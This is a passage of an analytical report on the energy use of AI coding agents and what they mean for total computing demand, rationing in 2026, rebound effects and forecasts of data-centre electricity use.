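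Cho and colleagues measured far lower energy use on the same set of bugs. They ran a single agent on Qwen3.6-27B, a model of the same size, and measured 57 kilojoules (16 Wh) per bug. Their agent wrote only 15,400 tokens per bug, less than a third as many. They also counted only the GPU's energy above idle, used a chip with faster memory, and stored each parameter in half the space. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, the energy fell to 2.9 Wh per bug.

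An agent can even run on a laptop. In *AgentStop* (2026), an agent on a local model that also uses about 3 billion parameters per token spent 3.0 Wh on each bug it failed to fix, about 3% of a large laptop battery. It fixed only 18.8% of the bugs. If successful runs used about as much, that is 16 Wh per bug fixed:

3.0 ÷ 0.188 ≈ 16 Wh

Energy per attempt therefore flatters a weak model.

Splitting the work among several agents used more energy in these tests, even when it saved tokens. Cho and colleagues found that HyperAgent, a multi-agent system, processed 1.6 million tokens per bug with the 27-billion-parameter model, while a single agent processed 2.7 million. But HyperAgent used 122 kilojoules and the single agent used 57, because HyperAgent wrote more than twice as much output. Its sub-agents kept reopening files that others had already read and copying out long extracts to report their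 findings. When Cho and colleagues replaced the searching sub-agents in two multi-agent systems with one that remembered its earlier searches and answered with short references, energy use fell by 11–30%. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared set-ups across 15 combinations of software task and hardware. Using no agent took the least energy in 11 of them, and a multi-agent set-up never took the least. Agents may still be worth the electricity if they succeed where a single answer fails.

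### How few sources the agent figures have

The TokWatt database puts agents on the same scale as other uses of AI. To compare estimates with different boundaries, Bahi multiplies accelerator-only figures by 1.72, the ratio of 0.24 to 0.14 Wh in Google's measurement, and whole-server figures by 1.13 for facility overhead. He then takes the median for each task:

| Task | Typical value (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Sources |
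|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 5 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 2 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 2 |
| Question about a 100,000-token text | 40 | Not given | 1 |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 2 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 |
| One coding-agent session | 321 | 41–1,200 | 2 |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 2 |

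By these figures, an agent task uses about 440 times as much energy as a chat answer. The adjustment for measurement boundaries is rough. It raises Google's narrow figure of 0.10 Wh to 0.17 Wh instead of 0.24 Wh, because it can't correct for the busier machines in that sample. The lack of data is a much bigger problem for the agent values.

All three agent values come from Couch and Hausfather, who describe only their own use. The 150 Wh for a task is Hausfather's energy per typed prompt, but a prompt is not always a whole task, since it may start an hour of work or only correct a detail. The 321 Wh for a session is the midpoint between Couch's 41 Wh and Hausfather's 600 Wh, so it represents neither person's use. Bahi calls the agent values the least certain in the database and attributes most of the range to the undisclosed energy of cache reads.

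The blog post *AI and Energy* gives a third user's estimate, of about 100 kWh for nearly two billion tokens in a month, mostly with Claude Code. That is 50 Wh per million tokens, close to Hausfather's 53, but it is also a user's estimate, so it adds another example of heavy use and little new evidence about energy per token. All three users wrote about their electricity use because they had noticed how much they used agents, and most users probably use far less.

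### Why a typical figure misleads

The electricity an organisation's prompts use depends on their mean energy, which a few long requests can raise a great deal. The common method of multiplying the number of prompts by a published median, such as 0.24 or 0.34 Wh, is therefore wrong. Google's median leaves out even more of the variation than most, because Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. If 80% of prompts went to a small model averaging 0.24 Wh and 20% to a reasoning model averaging 5 Wh, the published median would be 0.24 Wh, but the mean would be about 1.2 Wh.

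*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) estimated how far such figures misstate demand at Australian universities. The study simulated six types of request, from general chat to deep problem solving, on four plausible designs for a leading model. The median request used 0.297 Wh, in line with published figures, but the mean was 0.797 Wh. The most demanding 10% of requests used 58% of the electricity.

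Agents add a second error, because one visible message can set off many calls that nobody counts. Garland and Heneghan modelled a university with 20,000 students as it is now and in a 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents. Their published totals allow a comparison of four ways to work out a year's electricity:

| Method | 2026 | 2030 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Users' messages × median energy | 5.1 MWh | 19 MWh |
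| All calls to the model × median energy | 5.8 MWh | 42 MWh |
| All calls to the model × mean energy | 15 MWh | 112 MWh |
| Full simulation | 17 MWh | 287 MWh |

The simplest method underestimates electricity use by a factor of 3.4 in 2026, almost entirely because it uses the median instead of the mean. In the 2030 scenario, it underestimates use by a factor of 15. Even counting every call and using the mean gives only 39% of the 2030 total, because agents' calls have long contexts and are more often demanding types of request. Agents use 78% of the electricity in that scenario, up from about 8% in 2026, although there are only about two calls for every message.

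The 2030 scenario is a stress test, not a forecast, and its 287 MWh figure has a range of 42–831 MWh. Garland and Heneghan chose plausible values for how often people start agents because no university has published such data. They may have set the context too low for heavy users, since their agents add at most 50,000 tokens of context to a call, while Hausfather's calls averaged 229,000. They recommend that universities ask AI suppliers how many calls each kind of request triggers and the mean energy per call.

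## How agents have changed total demand for computing

A coding agent's task can take more than two hundred times as much computing as a short chat, but most people who use AI still mainly chat. The effect of agents on total demand depends on how many people use them and how much work each person gives them. AI companies do not publish agents' share of their computing, so the evidence comes from token totals, revenue and spending.

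### Token volumes since 2024

Google publishes the longest series of token counts. *I/O 2026* (2026), by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gives combined monthly totals for all of Google's products, including the AI answers in Search. Google also counts the tokens that pass through its API, which outside developers' programs use to call its models. The table adds figures from Google (2025), the investor Tunguz's *Google's 52x AI Growth* (2026), Pichai's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) and ANI's *Alphabet revenue jumps 25% to USD 127.6 billion*.

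| Date | All products, tokens per month | API, tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | – |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | – |
| October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion | 7 billion |
| February 2026 | – | 10 billion |
| April 2026 | – | 16 billion |
| May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion | 19 billion |
| July 2026 | – | 22 billion |
| October 2026 | – | 32 billion |

The total rose about 49-fold in the year to May 2025 and just under sevenfold the year after. API traffic more than quadrupled in the year to October 2026.

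OpenAI's API handled 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, according to the software vendor Panto, and 15 billion in April 2026, according to the blogger Ifrah. Both figures are second-hand, but the 2.5-fold growth they imply is close to Google's 2.3-fold growth over the same six months. Weekly tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models through one account, quadrupled between January and March 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. OpenRouter is a poor sample of the whole market, because its traffic also rises when developers move to it from elsewhere.

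### Why tokens overstate the growth in computing

Because most of an agent's tokens are cheap cache reads, a provider's token count can grow much faster than its workload. Take a service that handles 1 trillion tokens of chat a month and then adds 9 trillion tokens of agent work. At the relative prices used earlier, where a fresh input token costs 1, a chat token costs 4.2 on average and an agent token 0.14:

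| | Tokens | Average cost per token | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1 trillion | 4.2 | 4.2 trillion |
| Agent work | 9 trillion | 0.14 | 1.3 trillion |
| Total | 10 trillion | | 5.5 trillion |

Tokens rise tenfold and the cost rises by about 30%. Price probably understates the burden somewhat, because stored contexts also occupy scarce memory.

Pichai's totals don't separate cache reads from fresh text, and neither do the figures for single models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon processed more than 100 trillion tokens through the API in the two weeks after its launch, according to NDTV Profit's *Gemini Usage Hits All-Time High, Gemini 4 Neon Crosses 100 Trillion Tokens*. That is about 5 billion a minute, or a sixth of the API's October traffic, but it could have come from a modest number of agents rereading long contexts.

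### Agents, more users and longer answers

The API's share of Google's token traffic rose from 23% in October 2025, when the API handled seven billion tokens a minute (about 300 trillion a month), to 26% in May 2026. If agents were behind most of Google's growth, that share should have risen much more, because outside developers run their agents through the API.

Much of Google's growth came from people asking more questions. The Gemini app grew from 400 million monthly users in May 2025 to over 900 million a year later. Daily requests rose more than sevenfold, so the average user sent about three times as many. Few of these requests can have gone to Google's personal agent, Gemini Spark, which reached its first testers only in May 2026. Longer reasoning also raised demand without any agent. In simulations by Oviedo and colleagues, a long reasoned answer used about 13 times as much energy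 as an ordinary one.

Agents matter more at OpenAI. ChatGPT averaged about 905 million weekly users in the first quarter of 2026, fewer than in February. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Codex Helps Drive Nearly $6 Billion Quarter* reports that revenue still reached nearly $6 billion that quarter, helped by the coding agent Codex. User numbers have since recovered, and OpenAI counted 1.2 billion users in total in September. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Codex's weekly users had more than tripled since early February, to 1.6 million, while its weekly token use had grown fivefold. The growth in tokens therefore came mostly from an increase in users, though tokens per user also rose by up to two-thirds.

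By June Codex had 5 million weekly users, a fifth of them outside software, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026). That was about 0.6% of ChatGPT's audience, but a small group can matter a great deal. If each of them gave Codex one task a day that cost 230 times as much as a short chat:

5 million × 230 = 1.15 billion chats' worth of computing a day

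Each of ChatGPT's 905 million users would have to hold more than one short chat a day to match it. This comparison uses the 100-step example task from earlier, and real Codex tasks may be much smaller or larger.

Anthropic's revenue is the clearest evidence that agents raise demand, because the company sells mainly to businesses that use Claude for coding. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Chiam and colleagues credited its coding agent, Claude Code, with driving a $6 billion rise in February alone, and thought the rise would have been larger with more computing. Claude Code's annualised revenue was about $2.5 billion that month, according to the investor site inter.capital. Unless that figure predates the surge, most of the increase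 must have come from other products, including other companies' agents that run on Claude.

Existing customers probably account for about 60% of Anthropic's recent revenue growth, based on the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before a planned sale of shares to the public. Revenue rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. By September, customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The 60% is a rough estimate because the two figures cover different periods. Some existing customers also gave Claude to more employees, so their higher spending doesn't come only from greater use per person.

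The heaviest users are mostly people with agents. Users on Anthropic's Enterprise plan who do not use Claude Code spend under $75 a month on average (Rijo, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, 2026). The top 5% of Claude Code users on the plan spend about 20 times as much (华尔街见闻, *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, 2026). In a hypothetical company where five employees spend $1,500 a month each and 95 spend $75 each, the five would account for just over half the bill. Spending is also concentrated among companies, and Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue.

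Anthropic's Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude, found in September 2025 that 77% of businesses' API use delegated tasks outright, compared with about half of use in the Claude chat app. The 77% is an upper limit on agents' share of API requests at the time, because it also includes simpler programs, such as one that translates a document in a single call. It doesn't measure agents' share of computing, which could be higher because an agent makes many calls for each task.

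Processor sales offer some confirmation from outside the AI companies. Morgan Stanley estimates that agent systems need one ordinary processor for every GPU, while chat systems need one for every 12 GPUs, according to Hindustan Times. By that estimate, a one-gigawatt site with 410,000 GPUs would need 410,000 processors to run agents, compared with about 34,000 for chat. The market value of Intel, which makes such processors, more than doubled in the six months to spring 2026.

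### Research, training and the companies' own agents

Customers' agents are not the main reason that Anthropic buys more computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) divided the company's spending on computing using figures in the prospectus:

| Use of computing | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold |
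| Free use of Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4-fold |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |

Anthropic's spending rose by $6.6 billion. Paying customers account for about 21% of the increase, and training, research and internal use for at least 71%. Customers paid 14 times as much, but serving them cost only 2.3 times as much. The gap is partly due to cheaper serving and partly to the shortage, which kept Anthropic from serving everyone who wanted to buy. The 2.3-fold rise therefore measures the computing that customers received, and their demand grew by more.

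Computing used for research also includes agents. Rai reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic valued its employees' use of Claude at customer prices and found that the value rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, equivalent to doubling every month. In April the value passed the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. The computing itself costs Anthropic much less than the list price, since the company keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs. But if internal use kept doubling every month, it would soon rival any other use of the company's machines.

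Google has seen a similar rise on a smaller scale. Its internal developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion in May, according to Pichai. That was only about 3% of all Google's tokens. By October, OpenAI's researchers each ran nearly two agents around the clock, which suggests that research computing and agent computing are becoming hard to separate at the companies that build the models.

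### The rationing of 2026

In February 2026 Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google's AI Studio product for developers, guessed that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a single-digit percentage every day (PC Gamer, *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead*, 2026). Even 1% a day compounds to 38-fold in a year, so the guess can only describe a short period. The shortage began to affect customers in March.

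Anthropic began limiting use of its tools at busy times in March, and in April its service was down for about 30 minutes a day. OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, in March to free computing capacity. *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, by the investment-research firm Sacra, put Sora's cost at $15 million a day and linked the closure to OpenAI's shift towards coding agents. If that figure is right, Sora cost nearly a third of the $49 million a day that Anthropic spent on all its computing. On 20 April GitHub, the code-hosting service that Microsoft owns, stopped accepting new subscriptions for its coding assistant.

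Agents put particular strain on subscriptions because a customer who runs them all day pays the same flat monthly price as one who asks a few questions. A few heavy users can therefore make a profitable plan lose money. Anthropic changed its subscription plans that spring, apparently to curb use.

The clearest easing has come from OpenAI. On 29 September it reopened its $200-a-month plan and added a $500 plan with 25 times the usage of its cheaper Plus plan, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). OpenAI presumably expects to have enough machines to provide the usage it is selling in advance.

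Google and Anthropic remained short of computing capacity. Pichai said in July that Google was still "supply constrained". In October he reported heavy use of the new Gemini 4 Argon model despite limited capacity, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". The largest addition to its capacity is due in December, when SpaceX should finish delivering computing worth about $3.1 billion a month. That is twice Anthropic's average monthly spending on all computing in the first half of the year. Rents for AI chips were rising in late November, which suggests that the wider shortage had not ended.

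Some of the pressure may ease because customers spend less. Many companies had used up their token budgets for the whole year by May, according to Pichai, who was promoting a cheaper model at the time. In June OpenAI's Sam Altman called worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* found that some organisations had already cut back. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to stronger competition from OpenAI and others. If so, much of the demand moved to a rival's machines.

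### Efficiency gains

Providers continue to reduce the electricity needed for the same work. Elsworth and colleagues reported that the energy used by Google's median text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Part of the fall may come from sending ordinary questions to smaller models. The figure is for chat, where short prompts and large batches make savings easier than in agent work.

Other gains are smaller but more recent. Google's eighth-generation TPUs do up to twice as much work per watt as the previous generation. Anthropic said that customers pay about 40% less per task with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency. OpenAI now lets developers keep stored context for 12 hours, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI开发者工具升级* (2026), so an agent no longer has to process its context again after a slow test.

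### Rebound

Whether these gains reduce electricity use depends on how much more people do with AI. If energy per token falls threefold and the number of tokens rises tenfold, total energy use becomes:

10 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 times the original

Rebound is the part of the growth that the falling cost itself causes. Some growth would happen anyway, for instance because agents have become more capable. Suppose tokens would have risen fourfold without any improvement in efficiency:

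| | Tokens | Energy per token | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Growth without the efficiency gain | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Efficiency gain, no extra use | 4 | 1/3 | 1.3 |
| Efficiency gain, with extra use | 10 | 1/3 | 3.3 |

The efficiency gain could have saved 2.7 units of energy but saved only 0.7, so extra use cancelled about 75% of the potential saving. Electricity use more than tripled, but it would otherwise have quadrupled. If token use would only have doubled without the gain, the gain would have increased total energy use, an outcome economists call the Jevons paradox.

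Google's record fits the first of these patterns, though nobody can observe what would have happened without the efficiency gains. Its energy use per median prompt fell 33-fold in the same year that its monthly tokens rose 49-fold. If energy per token had fallen as fast as energy per median prompt, total energy use would still have risen by about half. By Tunguz's figures, Google's serving cost per unit fell by 78% in 2025 while API tokens rose 52-fold, which implies that total serving cost rose about 11-fold.

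Total energy use falls only if energy per token falls faster than the number of tokens grows. Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, which would offset only 40% growth in tokens. If tokens grew 4.6-fold a year, as Google's API traffic did, software and smaller models would have to cut energy per token by a further factor of 3.3 every year to keep energy use flat. Agents make this easier because they raise the share of tokens read from cache, which lowers the average energy per token without any new technology.

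The shortage of accelerators is a bigger obstacle to saving electricity through efficiency. While customers are waiting, a provider that needs fewer accelerators for its current work gives the spare ones to the next customers in line, and the machines draw about as much power as before. Efficiency then raises output, and it can reduce electricity use only once providers have served the customers who were waiting.

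Budgets would then matter most. A company that spends a fixed sum on AI buys three times as many tokens when their price falls by two-thirds. If the price falls in proportion to the energy used per token, the company's electricity use stays the same. It falls only if the company also cuts its spending. For sellers, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes the same condition, in which Anthropic's revenue can grow despite falling prices if use of Claude grows faster than the price per token declines. Investors who expect AI revenue to keep rising as prices fall are in effect betting on a large rebound in use.

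### When agents run

People chat mostly while they are awake, but an agent can work at any hour. Consider an invented site where chat draws 100 megawatts (MW) for twelve daytime hours and 40 MW for twelve hours at night. Agents need another 720 megawatt-hours a day:

| When the agents run | Daytime power | Night power |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 100 MW | 40 MW |
| Only in the daytime | 160 MW | 40 MW |
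| Around the clock | 130 MW | 70 MW |
| Only at night | 100 MW | 100 MW |

The three agent schedules use the same energy. Running agents at night is by far the cheapest because it needs no larger grid connection or extra accelerators. Running them around the clock raises both peak and minimum demand. Both schedules leave the site fewer quiet hours for repairs.

AI companies are selling both kinds of agent. Shivam (2026) reported in *OpenAI DevDay 2026* that OpenAI's Dots, launched in September, keep working after the user's first instruction, and that Codex tasks can now run in the cloud while the user's computer is asleep. Google's Gemini Spark and its search agents also work in the background at all hours. These product descriptions do not show how much computing such agents use at night.

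The evidence is mixed on whether agents' demand for computing still follows people's schedules. OpenAI's researchers average nearly two agents each around the clock, which requires many agents to work overnight. But Anthropic limited use during busy hours, so its customers still wanted far more computing at some times than at others. Some observers also attribute part of Anthropic's slower third quarter to the season, which would make sense if agents are idle when their users are on holiday.

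Many users are also unwilling to wait for results. OpenAI sells a service that runs GPT-6 Astra up to eight times as fast for six times the standard price, and people have no reason to pay for it on work that could run overnight. A developer may leave a large refactoring job until morning but want a bug fixed before lunch.

An agent is easiest to move between sites before it starts, when it has no stored context. By the end of the 100-step example it has 119,000 tokens of context, or about 12 GB at the 0.1 MB per token assumed earlier. To move it then, a provider would have to send that data to the new site or process the text again. Training is more flexible about location, and Google says it can now spread one training run over more than a million TPUs at several sites.

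Agents may affect a data centre's total electricity use less than the table suggests, because companies already fill quiet hours with other work. Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so machines that serve customers by day can train models or run experiments at night. At such a company, overnight agents displace research more than they add to the load. They would raise the minimum load mainly at sites that only serve users, where hourly measurements are lacking.

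## Electricity and computing forecasts once agents are counted

The world's data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and most forecasters expect that to at least double by 2030. Some forecasters multiply the number of chips shipped by the power each one needs, and others extend past growth. Utilities add up developers' requests for grid connections. A few researchers multiply the number of users by the energy each one uses in a day, which is the only one of these methods that can count agents explicitly.

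### Chip shipments times power

For AI sites, the calculation is:

electricity per year = accelerators × site power per accelerator × average load × 8,760 hours

If each accelerator needs 2.44 kW at the site's meter, a million need 2.44 GW. At an average load of 60–80%, they use 12.8–17.1 TWh a year. A full forecast also includes ordinary servers and subtracts retired machines.

The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a US government research centre, used this approach in 2024. According to Bahi, it found that American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023 and projected that they would use 325–580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7–12% of the country's electricity. *AI for AI* (2026) reports that they were using more than 200 TWh by 2025. Reaching the low end of LBNL's range from there would take growth of about 18% a year, and reaching the high end about 43%. Data centres worldwide used 17% more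 electricity in 2025 than in 2024, which is close to the rate needed for the low end.

The IEA also starts from server shipments. In the central scenario of its *Key questions on energy and AI* (spring 2026), manufacturers ship 2.2 times as many accelerators in 2030 as in 2025. By then they ship about 20 GW of AI servers a year, not counting cooling. AI-focused data centres use 465 TWh of electricity in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025, and all data centres together use 950 TWh.

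That is a cautious assumption. The IEA cites analysts who think memory makers can already supply enough HBM for up to 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. The central scenario therefore assumes that AI companies will install no more capacity in 2030 than the memory shortage allows now, although new memory fabs should open from 2027. One reason for caution is that new accelerators carry more memory each year, so the same HBM output equips fewer of them.

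The research firm Gartner breaks its forecast down by type of equipment. Gartner (2026) gives these figures in TWh:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers | 95 | 175 | 258 |
| Conventional servers | 193 | 195 | 200 |
| Cooling and other infrastructure | 159 | 195 | 243 |
| Total | 447 | 565 | 702 |

AI servers' electricity use is forecast to grow by 80 TWh in 2026 and 83 TWh in 2027. These nearly equal increases are consistent with supply limiting growth, and Gartner says the availability of power now constrains AI capacity.

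Gartner has revised its view of 2030 much more than the IEA has. Gartner (2025) forecast 980 TWh, and seven months later the firm raised this by at least 22%, although its estimate for 2025 had hardly moved. The IEA's latest figure comes from its *World Energy Outlook*, as Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports:

| Forecaster | Date | Worldwide data-centre use in 2030 |
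|---|---|---|
| IEA | April 2025 | 945 TWh |
| Gartner | November 2025 | 980 TWh |
| IEA | Spring 2026 | 950 TWh |
| Gartner | June 2026 | Over 1,200 TWh |
| IEA | November 2026 | 1,000 TWh |

Readers often confuse these annual totals with forecasts in gigawatts. Gartner expects 132 GW of data-centre capacity in 2026, which is a peak figure according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026). The 565 TWh for the same year is an average of 64.5 GW, or 49% of the peak. The IEA's outlook for 2030 implies almost the same ratio. It adds 120 GW by the end of the decade to today's 120 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The 1,000 TWh total is 48% of what 240 GW could use in a year. Epoch AI expects AI sites to average 60–80% of peak. A forecast of 100 GW could therefore mean about 420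 to 700 TWh a year.

This method accounts for agents only through chip orders and the hours that chips run. Agents may also be missing from the conventional server line in Gartner's table, which barely grows even though agents need many more ordinary processors than chatbots do. Gartner may count the processors inside AI racks as AI servers, in which case the omission is small.

### Extending past growth

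In EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute funded by the American electricity industry, estimated that the United States had 5 GW of AI capacity in August 2025. By extending recent trends, they forecast more than 50 GW by 2030, or growth of about 58% a year. Estimates based on chip deliveries, cloud companies' capital spending and data on individual sites showed broadly similar growth. They also expected a single leading training run to need more than 4 GW by 2030, up from 100–150 MW.

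Their result depends heavily on the starting point. Epoch AI's later count of chips sold gives a maximum of about 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025. If 72% of that was in the United States, in line with its share of AI computing, the country had up to roughly 20 GW, four times the estimate from a few months earlier. Starting from 20 GW, growth of 58% a year would lead to about 200 GW in 2030, and reaching 50 GW would take growth of only 20% a year.

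The growth rate matters as much. Starting from the rough 45 GW running worldwide in late 2026:

| Growth per year | AI capacity in late 2030 |
|---|---|
| 25% | 110 GW |
| 35% | 149 GW |
| 50%, as in 2026 | 228 GW |

The IEA's outlook falls towards the lower end. It expects the world to add 120 GW, of which about three-quarters, or 90 GW, is for AI. Adding that to 45 GW gives 135 GW, or growth of 32% a year, though the IEA and Epoch AI count capacity differently.

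Capital spending provides a separate check on the recent trend. The IEA estimates that an advanced AI data centre costs $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt, including chips, and that the leading cloud companies and neoclouds plan to spend $715 billion in 2026. That would buy 14–18 GW, and Epoch AI's totals suggest that capacity grew by about 15 GW in the year. The match is partly coincidence, because some of the money pays for sites that will open later or for ordinary computing.

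The same method can give a reassuringly low forecast if it assumes slow growth. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that electricity use by six large technology firms will rise from 118 TWh in 2024 to 239–295 TWh in 2030, or 13–17% a year. The IEA found that use by four of the six grew by 20% in 2024. If the six firms' combined use grew by 20% a year, it would reach about 350 TWh in 2030, well above the forecast range.

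A forecast that extends past trends reflects demand from agents only if they were already in use during the years its data cover. EPRI's data end in mid-2025, before the surge in coding agents.

### Requests for grid connections

Utilities base their plans on developers' requests to connect to the grid. In Texas, requests from large customers, about three-quarters of them data centres, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to 130 GW in April 2025 and more than 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record demand is about 85 GW. In Alberta, Canada, requests reached 16 GW, also above the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily capped new connections at 1.2 GW.

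Much of the capacity that developers request from utilities will never be built. A developer that wants one 500 MW site and applies to four utilities puts 2,000 MW in their queues. Each utility sees a plausible project and can't identify the 1,500 MW of duplicates without comparing all four queues. Developers also tend to request bigger connections than they need at first and then fill their buildings gradually. The IEA therefore warns against using project pipelines alone to estimate demand.

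Grid operators count only part of the capacity that data centres request, but they have to guess how much. ERCOT, the Texas operator, forecast 33 GW of new demand from data centres in 2025, about a third of the roughly 100 GW that *AI for AI* says is planned in the state. That is close to the share of power plant requests that developers have not withdrawn since 2000, which is 28%, but nobody knows whether data centres will follow the same pattern.

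Plans for gas plants are inflated in much the same way. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that in August 2026 the IEA counted about 180 GW of planned gas plants linked to American data centres. A few months earlier, the IEA had expected on-site gas to power only 15–27 GW of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

Tracking construction removes most of the duplicates. The IEA follows 93 large AI sites by satellite, and their capacity rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026. Their capacity should reach about 50 GW when they are complete. Epoch AI lists 96 operating sites with 19.6 GW in November, which is broadly consistent with the IEA's figure. Satellite images don't show sites where construction hasn't started, so this method gives little information about 2030.

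Even careful project lists can produce inconsistent totals. CSIS used SemiAnalysis data on chip orders and individual sites to forecast 80 GW in the United States by 2030, using 800 TWh a year. But 80 GW running continuously would use only 701 TWh a year. The two figures are consistent if the 80 GW excludes cooling and the computers run at nearly full power. At Epoch AI's average loads, with 20% added for cooling, the same sites would use about 500–670 TWh a year.

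A developer's request for power may reflect the demand it expects from agents, but the utility sees only a place, a date and a number of megawatts. It cannot tell whether several requests are based on the same optimistic view of agents.

Forecast errors matter most in the places where data centres cluster. Data centres account for less than 10% of the growth in global electricity demand that the IEA expects to 2030, but they already use 20–30% of the electricity in those places. Chen and colleagues forecast that by 2030 the six firms' data centres in Ireland will need nearly half as much power as the country generates, compared with under 10% in Texas, and that different expansion plans could change a region's total by up to 30%.

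### Use times energy per task

Bahi's TokWatt database includes a formula that turns personal use into power:

average power in GW = billions of people × Wh per person per day ÷ 24

Chat alone needs little electricity. One billion short answers a day, at 0.34 Wh each, need an average of 14 MW. The IEA made a similar estimate for 10 billion requests a day, about the number of internet searches worldwide. At 1 Wh per request, a generous figure that allows for some harder questions, they would use about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use now. Most of the planned capacity must therefore be for other work.

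If 1% of those 10 billion requests were agent tasks using 150 Wh each, the total would rise to about 9 TWh. At 10%, it would rise to 58 TWh.

Suppose 50 million people each use agents as heavily as Hausfather did. His 170 kWh over eight weeks comes to about 3 kWh, or 20 prompts, a day:

0.05 × 3,000 ÷ 24 = 6.25 GW

That is 55 TWh a year, nearly a tenth of Gartner's 2026 total for all data centres. At an average load of 60%, the sites would need about 10.4 GW of capacity, close to a quarter of the AI capacity now running.

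Bahi's most demanding scenario has a billion people each asking for 20 short answers and delegating ten tasks a day:

1 × (20 × 0.34 + 10 × 150) ÷ 24 ≈ 63 GW

The ten tasks account for nearly all of this power, which is about the average that Gartner expects all the world's data centres to draw in 2026. Supplying it would take about 105 GW of capacity at 60% load. Because energy per task is uncertain, Bahi's range runs from 25 to 122 GW. In a milder scenario, where a billion people use a mixture of chat, reasoning, images and one agent task a day, they draw 7.3 GW, and the agent task accounts for 85% of that.

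These results leave out training and research. Anthropic spent about a quarter of its computing budget on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, so its total demand was several times what those customers used. The results also leave out idle machines. Garland and Heneghan add 31% for uneven demand, network equipment and spare capacity, following Oviedo and colleagues. Dividing by a 60% load already covers most of this slack, so a forecaster who did both would count that part twice.

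### Which assumption matters most

The formula simply multiplies the number of users, tasks per day and energy per task, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. Their importance depends on how far each could plausibly move. The table varies one at a time from the central case of 50 million people, 20 tasks and 150 Wh, which gives 6.25 GW:

| Assumption | Range | Average power |
|---|---|---|
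| People using agents heavily | 5 million to 1 billion | 0.6–125 GW |
| Tasks per person per day | 2 to 50 | 0.6–15.6 GW |
| Energy per task | 15 to 290 Wh | 0.6–12.1 GW |

The number of users matters most. Five million people used OpenAI's Codex each week in June 2026, and more than a billion now use OpenAI's products. The top of the range is still unlikely, because it assumes that a billion people each delegate 20 coding-sized tasks a day. Later users will probably delegate less, which would partly offset the growth in users. Bahi's assumption of ten tasks each for a billion people is already extreme.

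People's attention limits the number of tasks they can start by hand, but background agents loosen that limit. OpenAI's researchers already average about 46 hours of agent work per person per day. If that became common, tasks per person would be a much bigger source of uncertainty than the table suggests.

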